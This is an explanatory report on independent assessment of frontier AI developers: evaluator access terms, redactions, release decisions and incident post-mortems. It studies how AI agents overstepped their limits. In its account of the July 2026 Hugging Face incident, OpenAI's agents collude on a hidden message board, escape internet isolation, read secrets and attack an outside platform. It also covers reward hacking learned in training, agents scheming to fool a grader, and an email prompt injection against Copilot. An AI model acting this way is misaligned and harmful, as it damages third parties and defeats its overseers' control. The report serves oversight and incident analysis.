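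An assessment can last for a fixed period, run until the evaluators have answered their questions, or continue indefinitely. A fixed period is easiest to plan, but nobody knows beforehand how long the work will take. The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack was meant to take two days on site and took six. GovAI recommends continuous assessment because companies keep changing their models and monitoring. Until that is possible, it would accept flexible reviews. Continuous assessment is sensible for the largest developers, but there probably aren't enough evaluators to keep a permanent team at every company.

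Timing matters most when the assessment isn't continuous, because a company that decides each time whether to invite evaluators may do so when it expects a good result. GovAI therefore recommends regular reviews, with extra ones after serious incidents or major changes. Food and nuclear inspectors also make unannounced visits, which give a company no time to prepare. These would be harder to arrange at an AI company that has to vet visitors and set up laptops for them, though a team already inside can make surprise checks fairly easily.

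GovAI recommends agreeing the terms in advance, and its suggested terms largely match the clauses of the testing contract described earlier. It also discusses *cooling-off periods*, during which an evaluator couldn't take a job at the company or its competitors. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year after leaving their agency before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. A similar rule for AI evaluators would protect trade secrets and reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it would make recruitment harder in a small field. Cooling-off periods for AI evaluators are only a proposal so far, and the terms Transluce has published for its work at OpenAI don't include one.

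GovAI recommends a detailed public report at least every three months. The company could redact only narrow categories of sensitive information, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. The company would then publish its plans for acting on the recommendations. Disclosure in practice has been much more restricted. After their summer pilot, METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report but published only a broad summary, according to CNA. They couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

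Evaluators also need to know whom to tell about an urgent problem. GovAI wants a senior employee to be formally responsible for the company's response, with serious or unresolved concerns going to the board or another oversight body. Later, the most serious cases should go to a government body if the company fails to act. METR's public account of its Anthropic pilot describes no such formal route, although Anthropic acted quickly on some serious findings. At OpenAI, Transluce has a formal route for taking disagreements to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings.

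### How the terms compare with the pledges

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-level" or "employee-like". Apollo's access is also narrower than Altman promised, covering only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR unless it falls into an excluded category.

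| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What evaluators can see | Roughly what internal risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Code, data, training results and checkpoints relevant to the agreed claims | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Whom they can talk to | Employees, who should share information outside the excluded categories | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
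| What they can publish | Findings without Anthropic's approval, subject to narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly | Its conclusions, subject to redactions and a rule on what employees say | Its findings on released models, subject to redactions |

Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls *attestation*, or Apollo can establish it some other way. For example, if an engineer says that the team ignored a warning during training, but Apollo can't find the warning in the records and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can't report what the engineer said. It can say that OpenAI declined to attest to something, and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule has a fair justification, since employees can be mistaken or speak about things they don't know well. But it gives OpenAI most control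 over the kind of evidence that evaluators can get only by being inside the company.

The restriction on what Transluce can publish about internal models is harder to justify. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about that model. Studying the risks of internal models is one of the main reasons for evaluators to work inside a company, and the public won't see these results directly. The board's committee will get them, which is a safeguard if its members act on them.

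Other terms give the evaluators more protection. OpenAI can't redact Apollo's findings or withhold data just because they are unfavourable. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI and will document its working conditions using AEF-1. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

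Critics mostly object that the terms fall short of what OpenAI promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve evaluators and choose whom they interview, and that it gave each organisation different terms. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. It also notes that METR had proposed a broader study of alignment in October, and that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed study would be "less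 expansive".

OpenAI replies that there are no standards for embedded assessments yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can ask the company for statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. AI companies also worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals.

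OpenAI is right that standards are lacking, and Anthropic said much the same when it announced its work with Accenture. But Anthropic gave METR much broader terms a month later, so the lack of standards can't be the whole explanation. Concern about secrets explains more, and it is a good reason to limit access to Slack, where discussions of safety may be mixed with personal messages and business plans. OpenAI could still give evaluators access to the channels where staff discuss safety tests and incidents.

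Anthropic's terms have limits too. METR is the only evaluator Reuters places in the top tier, and SecureBio still needs permission to publish. Reuters also reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. thezvi credits OpenAI with choosing good evaluators and starting voluntarily, but says the first phase doesn't meet Altman's pledge. This is a fair judgement, and the follow-up with Transluce will be an early sign of whether OpenAI intends to fulfil the pledge.

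### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026, between the pledges and the November agreements. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that the company accused them of mishandling confidential information, including by passing material to an outside safety organisation. The first reports did not identify the information or the organisation.

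According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages with the researcher to disappear. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute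 over AI risks* (2026), Balesni denied leaking intellectual property, and a letter from the three researchers said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI rejected this account in an October 9 statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described, and that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The company didn't say what the further breach was. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that it also didn't say whether it had told the researchers.

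The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Someone hiding a leak might use disappearing messages, but so might someone who values privacy. OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish without revealing the secrets it wants to protect, and the researchers can't rebut an accusation that nobody has spelled out. An outside lawyer acceptable to both sides could examine the evidence confidentially and say whether it supports the dismissals.

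The dispute also involves model architecture, which both companies guard closely. Anthropic doesn't let METR see details of it because the company considers the risk of a leak too high. But the dismissed researchers had warned inside OpenAI that new architectures could make models harder to understand or control. If a new design makes a model's reasoning unreadable, evaluators who can't learn about the design may find out only when their monitoring stops working. A company could tell one or two vetted evaluators about planned designs and let them publish only whether people will still be able to monitor the model.

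According to Boise State Public Radio, Apollo's terms require assessors to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on the approved list. An employee who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs may decide not to make contact. GovAI wants agreements to preserve whistleblowing rights explicitly, and that protection should cover employees who speak to evaluators as well as the evaluators.

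Korbak had also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, though its scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

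## Reporting the findings and deciding whether to release

When testers finish, they write a draft report, and the developer usually reads it before the public does. The published version can differ from the draft for bad reasons or for good ones, such as correcting a mistake.

### From the tester's draft to the system card

The developer first checks the draft for factual errors. Testers need this check because they may have mixed up two checkpoints or blamed the model for an error caused by a faulty tool. But the developer can also use it to dispute the conclusions, and a tester who hopes to be invited back may soften them. Readers can notice this only if the tester publishes both the draft and the final report, or lists the changes.

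METR (2026) published two reviews of part of Anthropic's February 2026 *risk report*, the company's own account of how dangerous its models are: one of the original and one of the revision it expected Anthropic to make. It recommended the review of the original. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the report's evidence did not establish its conclusion. METR accepted the conclusion anyway because newer evidence supported it. METR (2026) had also published two reviews of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix on the differences. Without the original reviews, people who read only a corrected report would not know what the evaluator had caught.

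The developer then removes confidential material, which can include figures, and the report may not show that anything was removed. METR's Frontier Risk Report states that the four companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except in the places it marks. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether a report is complete, and they should be suspicious of a firm conclusion with no figures to support it.

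Next, the tester has to finish a report that leaves out some of the evidence behind its conclusions. Readers may think the evidence they can see was enough to reach those conclusions. Testers can prevent this by listing public and non-public evidence separately, as METR (2026) did when it reviewed the Opus 4.6 report.

Finally, the developer summarises the outside work in the system card, which many more people will read than the tester's report. The summary might truthfully say that outside testers found no serious problem but omit that they had four days and dropped some of their tests. Readers can check the summary against the tester's own report, comparing the model version, the test dates and the most serious criticism. If the tester has published nothing, readers have to rely on the developer's summary.

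A summary can mislead even when every word is true. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had greatly sped up the company's research, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. A reader of the public version could easily have assumed a much lower figure, such as 1.3. Anthropic was summarising its own analysis, but a developer can condense a tester's findings in the same way.

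### What a usable report contains

A reader needs the following details to judge an outside test.

- Version: the exact checkpoint, which safeguards were on, and whether the public will get the same version.
- Access: what the testers could see and change, and what the developer refused to show them.
- Time: the dates on which they had a working model, and any tests they dropped.
- Elicitation: the prompts, tools, token budget and any further training.
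- Number of runs: how many times the model attempted each task, with the uncertainty in the score.
- Baseline: how people or earlier models did on the same tasks, and who those people were.
- Limits: what the results don't cover, and which conclusions depend on redacted evidence.
- Conflicts of interest: payments, free tokens, shares, and past or possible future jobs.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks. It has 28 criteria in six categories and includes examples meant to show exemplary reporting. The categories cover how the test relates to a threat, how the testers built and scored it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model performed, how its performance compares with a baseline, and how the testers interpreted the results. Developers can use the standard to write a report, and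 outsiders can use it to assess one. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies it to three developers' reports from the spring of 2025, all published before the standard.

In the elicitation category, for example, SecureBio disclosed that GPT-5.5 still had its trained refusals when it attempted protein-design tasks. Without that detail, readers might have taken a low score as evidence that the model couldn't do the tasks.

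STREAM is meant for developers' reports, so outside testers also need to disclose their access and conflicts of interest. Its categories also work for other subjects, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good report to try them on.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from using AI to do the research. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff numbers, and the computing power Anthropic used for training. As usual,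 METR accepted free tokens but no payment.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was about 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The table applies STREAM's six categories to the assessment.

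| Category | What METR published | What readers lack |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | If AI speeds up AI research, dangerous abilities could appear suddenly | Good evidence that the gains extend to open-ended research |
| Building and scoring the test | AECI, including scores for unreleased models | The detailed description of the data, which Anthropic redacted |
| Elicitation | METR relied on scores that Anthropic supplied | Any independent test of the unreleased models |
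| Performance | An estimate of 1.9, its interval, and results under other assumptions | More detailed estimates of the acceleration |
| Baseline | Anthropic's progress from March 2024 to October 2025 | A settled answer on whether that period was unusually slow |
| Interpretation | Reasons why the estimate could be too high or too low | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Redaction did not cause all of these gaps. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it couldn't check whether Anthropic had tested them well. Not asking was reasonable for a study of the company's rate of progress, but it means the most important data points come from Anthropic.

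The confidence interval also understates the real uncertainty, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not METR's choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate also depends on the baseline. If Anthropic's scores should have been rising by 13 points a year in the earlier period instead of 10, a later rate of 19 would be an acceleration of only about 1.5. With models from every developer included, METR's estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

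METR also used interviews, surveys and other internal data. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's contribution.

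Staff gave a much higher figure for their own work in informal Slack polls. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the results.

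### What Anthropic removed and why

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything in it that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. In a few cases, Anthropic had also judged information too sensitive to show METR.

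These terms were weaker than the ones Anthropic gave METR in October for its employee-like access. Reuters reported that the October terms require redactions to be narrow and allow METR to question them publicly. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the November assessment was separate from that arrangement and had begun well before it.

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table and notes elsewhere in the text describe every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions, so readers can see which conclusions depend on hidden evidence. For example, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that could stop progress from speeding up further, such as a shortage of data or computing power.

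Such a table can't show how strong the hidden evidence is, or sometimes even which conclusion it supports. If it listed a measure of training efficiency as something METR had seen but couldn't discuss, readers would know that METR had considered it, but not whether efficiency had doubled or barely changed. METR adds that some of the redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

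Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because if the report explained exactly which methods had doubled Anthropic's pace, competitors could copy them, and the risks METR worries about would grow. McCandlish, who had also cited commercial sensitivity, said Anthropic was still weighing its decision.

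The same secrecy also protects Anthropic's business. The company was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Investors might like to hear that progress had doubled, so letting METR publish that conclusion is only weak evidence that Anthropic would allow a damaging one. Anthropic also let METR write that the company's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", which is better evidence.

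Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents evaluators as a solution to the problem of confidential evidence, because they see what the public can't and share evidence and reasoned conclusions. This works best when experts agree on how to interpret the results. If they agreed beforehand that a certain score on a biology test was dangerous, an evaluator could confirm that a model had reached it without publishing the questions.

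There is no such agreement about AI speeding up its own development. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes a related point about the risk of losing control of AI. She argues that evaluators cannot simply verify companies' claims, because the science is too young to have settled methods for doing so. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. The November assessment supports her argument, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

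Even so, readers can conclude from partly public evidence that Anthropic's models have probably been improving faster on benchmark tasks since late 2025. thezvi notes that an earlier Anthropic system card gave an estimate of about 1.7, which rose to about 1.9 when METR added newer internal models. The data from released models alone could also reflect a single jump when Mythos appeared. Results from the internal models make a lasting change more likely, but outsiders can't test those models.

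It is harder to judge how much of the increase is due to AI. METR is confident that Anthropic's training computing power did not start growing faster, which rules out one obvious alternative explanation. But the 80 percent figure is a guess, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the answer.

METR saw no significant bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months. This finding matters a great deal because the pace could keep increasing without bottlenecks. It also deserves the most caution of any of the findings, because Anthropic redacted the analysis and METR writes that its understanding changed several times as it received more detail.

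A second evaluator could read the full report and say publicly whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. Anthropic could also agree to publish the redacted parts after a year or two, when they would be less useful to competitors. thezvi would go further and have Congress subpoena the full report.

### Who decides on release

The developer decides whether to release a model, and none of the agreements described so far gives testers a veto. It is often unclear who inside the company makes the decision. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34 percent. Most of the policies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development,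 and did not make clear who had the final say.

Only Anthropic described in detail a role resembling an executive in charge of risk, and seven companies scored zero on internal audits. McCandlish, now Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, is a co-founder and so hardly independent of the company. The scores measure what companies had written down, so a company could do better or worse in practice. But a tester with an urgent finding needs to know who can act on it, and could seldom find that out from these policies.

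Outside findings can have some legal weight. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety policy, and an outside tester might find evidence of a violation. But Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promises only to consider outside advice, it would also be hard to catch the company breaking that promise.

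Developers could give outside findings more weight by deciding beforehand how they will respond to them. Stelling and colleagues favour rules that pair a level of risk with a required level of protection. For example, OpenAI could have promised not to release GPT-5.6 Sol widely until it refused at least 90 percent of SecureBio's high-risk prompts. SecureBio's finding that the model refused 66 percent would then have automatically delayed the wider release. One drawback is that a developer could train its model to refuse those particular prompts, but everyone would know what a bad result meant.

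### When outside findings have changed something

Most of the documented effects are repairs to safeguards. Developers made or reported such repairs after the government tests that Brundage and colleagues describe, and after the 2026 pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's reviews also led it to expect changes in the wording of Anthropic's risk reports.

None of these cases shows an outside finding delaying or stopping a release. Other cases may have gone unreported, because a developer that postpones a launch after a private warning has little reason to announce it. But on the public evidence, outside testers have helped make models safer without clearly affecting whether or when companies release them.

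Some findings are published too late to affect a release. Twenty-five days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI published its finding that the model had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, though OpenAI may have known about it earlier. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5, and it covered the models Anthropic had on July 15, almost four months earlier. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy, along with new safety and security measures.

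In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had called off the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons. In the company's own tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The decision shows that a company can act on a bad result even when that means cancelling a launch. But outsiders can't tell how bad the result was, or whether OpenAI would hold back another model that did equally badly.

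UK AISI had reported the same kind of problem in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI kept on the market. This doesn't prove that OpenAI takes its own findings more seriously than other people's, because UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra with the model's hacking filters off, and GPT-6.1 Astra may have behaved much worse. OpenAI could help answer the question by publishing both models' results on the same test.

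## Writing a post-mortem after an incident

Much of the evidence a developer needs to write a useful post-mortem disappears quickly, so the work starts while the incident is still going on.

1. Contain the incident. Stop the system and cut off any access it has gained.
2. Preserve the logs before anyone repairs or deletes anything.
3. Build the timeline, with a source for every entry.
4. Find the causes, both in the AI system and in its surroundings.
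5. Name the barriers that failed, meaning every control that should have prevented or revealed the incident.
6. Assign corrective actions, each with a deadline and a person responsible for it.
7. Test whether those actions would stop a repeat.
8. State what remains unknown.

Investigators often have to return to an earlier step, for example when they identify a possible cause and have to look for logs they hadn't thought to keep. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good case to work through because the developer, the victim and outside investigators all published accounts of it.

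### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a very persistent research model that it never planned to release. In ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI had switched off its hacking filters for the test. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

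About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers wrote with one from Redwood Research. The board was inside a shared service that agents used to install software. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

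The attack ran from July 11 to July 13. OpenAI says agents used login details they found on the public internet, ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, says the customer content the agents reached consisted of five datasets, all apparently connected to hacking tests.

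Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13 and announced the intrusion three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack driven "end to end" by an autonomous AI agent system. The company didn't know whose system it was and reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

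### Containing the incident and keeping the logs

Containment has to be fast. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research systems, where agents were still carrying out break-ins. OpenAI began stopping the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 secrets from the service that stores the company's passwords and access keys. OpenAI is now building a tool that can stop every run of a given test at once.

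A developer also needs to know where its models are running. OpenAI's staff reported on July 23 that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on July 29 they found another checkpoint still in use. Keeping an up-to-date list of every running copy before anything goes wrong would make this step much easier.

Containment can destroy evidence, because wiping a compromised machine removes the attacker's traces along with the attacker. OpenAI rightly kept a copy of the storage when it took the package service offline on July 5 after an earlier break-in.

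*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep all inputs and outputs of the model and of each piece of software around it, along with the exact model version, its settings, and a record of what each tool did. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) adds organisational records, such as design changes, documented safeguards and how staff escalate problems. When nobody acted on an alert recorded in the technical logs, only the organisational records are likely to explain why.

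Routine deletion can easily erase all this. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. If OpenAI had deleted its research logs after 30 days, it would have lost the agents' first messages, from May, before it investigated in July. Developers should suspend automatic deletion as soon as they open an incident. Keeping complete logs is bad for users' privacy, so Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in the incident report and giving investigators fuller ones on request.

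The logs should also be stored where the agents can't change them. The copy of the message board that METR received was made on July 20, a day after agents had gained enough control of the service to edit or delete messages. METR thinks the agents probably didn't alter the board much, but can't rule out that they did.

### Building the timeline

The starting date largely determines what a timeline can explain. If this one started on July 11, the incident would look like a three-day attack with no lead-up. OpenAI's list of events goes back to April, and most of the useful lessons come from the weeks before the attack.

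| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent that can't find a file leaves a note asking other agents for it |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet, and around this time an OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | An alert leads staff to the message board, but on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| July 4 to 6 | The agents' activity crashes the package service; OpenAI finds that they had taken control of it, and rebuilds it |
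| July 7 | Hacking tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and start new message boards |
| July 10 | An agent finds working Hugging Face login details and shares them |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts the investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the attack |
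| August 26 | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

No single organisation could have built this table. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, partly from logs the agents had left on an outside computing service, according to its own timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The daily breakdown in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates 7,677 of these actions, about 44 percent, to July 11. But Hugging Face could see only what the agents did, while OpenAI also had their chains of thought.

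The two companies made the connection by comparing what each had found. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had seen the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. If a victim keeps details like these, the developer can check its own logs against them.

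Investigators also need to check when events happened. METR's transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but none for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate those. They tested their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

### Finding the causes

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into three classes. They borrow the approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from the last mistake to the conditions that made it likely.

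| Class of cause | What it covers | Records that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, the developer's standing instructions (the *system prompt*), and the software connecting the model to its tools | System prompts, change logs, technical documentation, logs from the connecting software |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools available, and the information the agent received | User prompts, web pages and other outside material, tool versions, permissions and errors |
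| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out an action properly | Reasoning traces, answers, and tool calls |

Reasoning traces and records of the agent's actions can also help with the other two classes. To re-run an incident, investigators need the exact model version and its configuration, including how much randomness the model uses. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" as a label for a visible flaw in behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do. They also warn that the reasoning a model writes down may not match how it reached its answer.

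When records are missing, investigators may be able to establish what happened but not why. In 2025, researchers showed that a malicious email with hidden instructions could get Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to reveal private information. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's own requests, or it may have recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Ezell and colleagues could not determine the cause because the public advisories don't include the reasoning traces that could help distinguish these explanations. The repair depends on the cause, since a better way of labelling outside text might fix the first problem but do little for the second.

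Public databases contain even less detail. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) describes the July attack in a few lines, which is enough to include it in incident counts but too little to explain it.

OpenAI had far better records, and they point to causes of every class. The main system factor was training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without access to the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and was rewarded. OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought from training and found that cheating and probing of off-limits systems had both become more common over time. It had also trained its models to work together using an official tool, and some had learned to set up unofficial channels when that tool was off.

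The context gave agents a reason to use those habits. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task ((0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47). METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way.

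This doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the attack. Agents with hard tasks also tend to work longer, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. Investigators could separate the two effects by giving agents the same large budget on solvable and unsolvable tasks in a sealed environment, then comparing how often they cheat.

The agents' clearest cognitive error was believing that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They concluded this after reading the paper that introduced ExploitGym, but OpenAI had no such check. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task within about four hours. An agent could have submitted its calculated flag and passed, but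 hundreds of agents instead spent days looking for a way to fool the check they imagined.

Agents' decision-making also failed. Their reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task, and METR says they also recognised that it was unethical. They joined in anyway, reasoning that the research would help the other agents.

### Naming the barriers that failed

A post-mortem should cover both the agents' behaviour and the barriers developers have to catch such behaviour. OpenAI's report has enough detail to list the main barriers.

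| Barrier | How it failed | What OpenAI changed or plans to change |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Agents got out through the shared package service | It removed the service from the affected research environment and is adding independent layers of network control |
| Separation between agents | Agents used the same service and could leave each other notes | It is isolating, restricting or replacing shared services |
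| Monitoring of chains of thought | It focused on internal coding work, not research tests | It aims to cover all work in which a model has tools |
| Response to alerts | On-call staff let the test continue on June 27 | Staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
| Escalation inside the company | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise how important the message board was | It is setting rules on what staff must escalate and who can stop a test |

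Several of these failures happened weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. The worst failure was probably the response to the June 27 alert. The staff who followed it up found agents using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, and linked this to an ExploitGym run. They had most of what they needed to prevent the attack two weeks later.

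OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought the test could go on. They may have had no rule for agents that misbehave during a hacking test, where some alarming activity is normal, or they may have worried about ruining an expensive run. A post-mortem can include the reason without naming or blaming anyone, and here that explanation would help other developers more than another page on the software flaws. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to incidents of this kind.

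### Assigning corrective actions and testing them

A corrective action should be specific enough for someone to check later. "Improve monitoring" is too vague, but a reviewer can check an action such as "page a member of the security team within 30 minutes of a serious warning". OpenAI's plan includes some actions this specific, but it has no completion dates, and many of its items are still in development. Although OpenAI names impossible tasks as one of the main causes, the plan also has no step for finding and removing them, so readers can't tell whether that work is under way.

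Repairs need testing because they often fix only the flaw that investigators know about. OpenAI brought its rebuilt package service online early on July 6, after closing the route the agents had used to take control of it. The service rejected the agents' first three attempts to reach outside addresses, and hacking tests resumed the next day. Just after midnight on July 8, agents reached the internet again by another route.

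A better test would have been to put a capable agent in a copy of the system with no real internet connection and instruct it to get out. OpenAI is now developing regular automated tests in which its own models look for weaknesses in its research systems.

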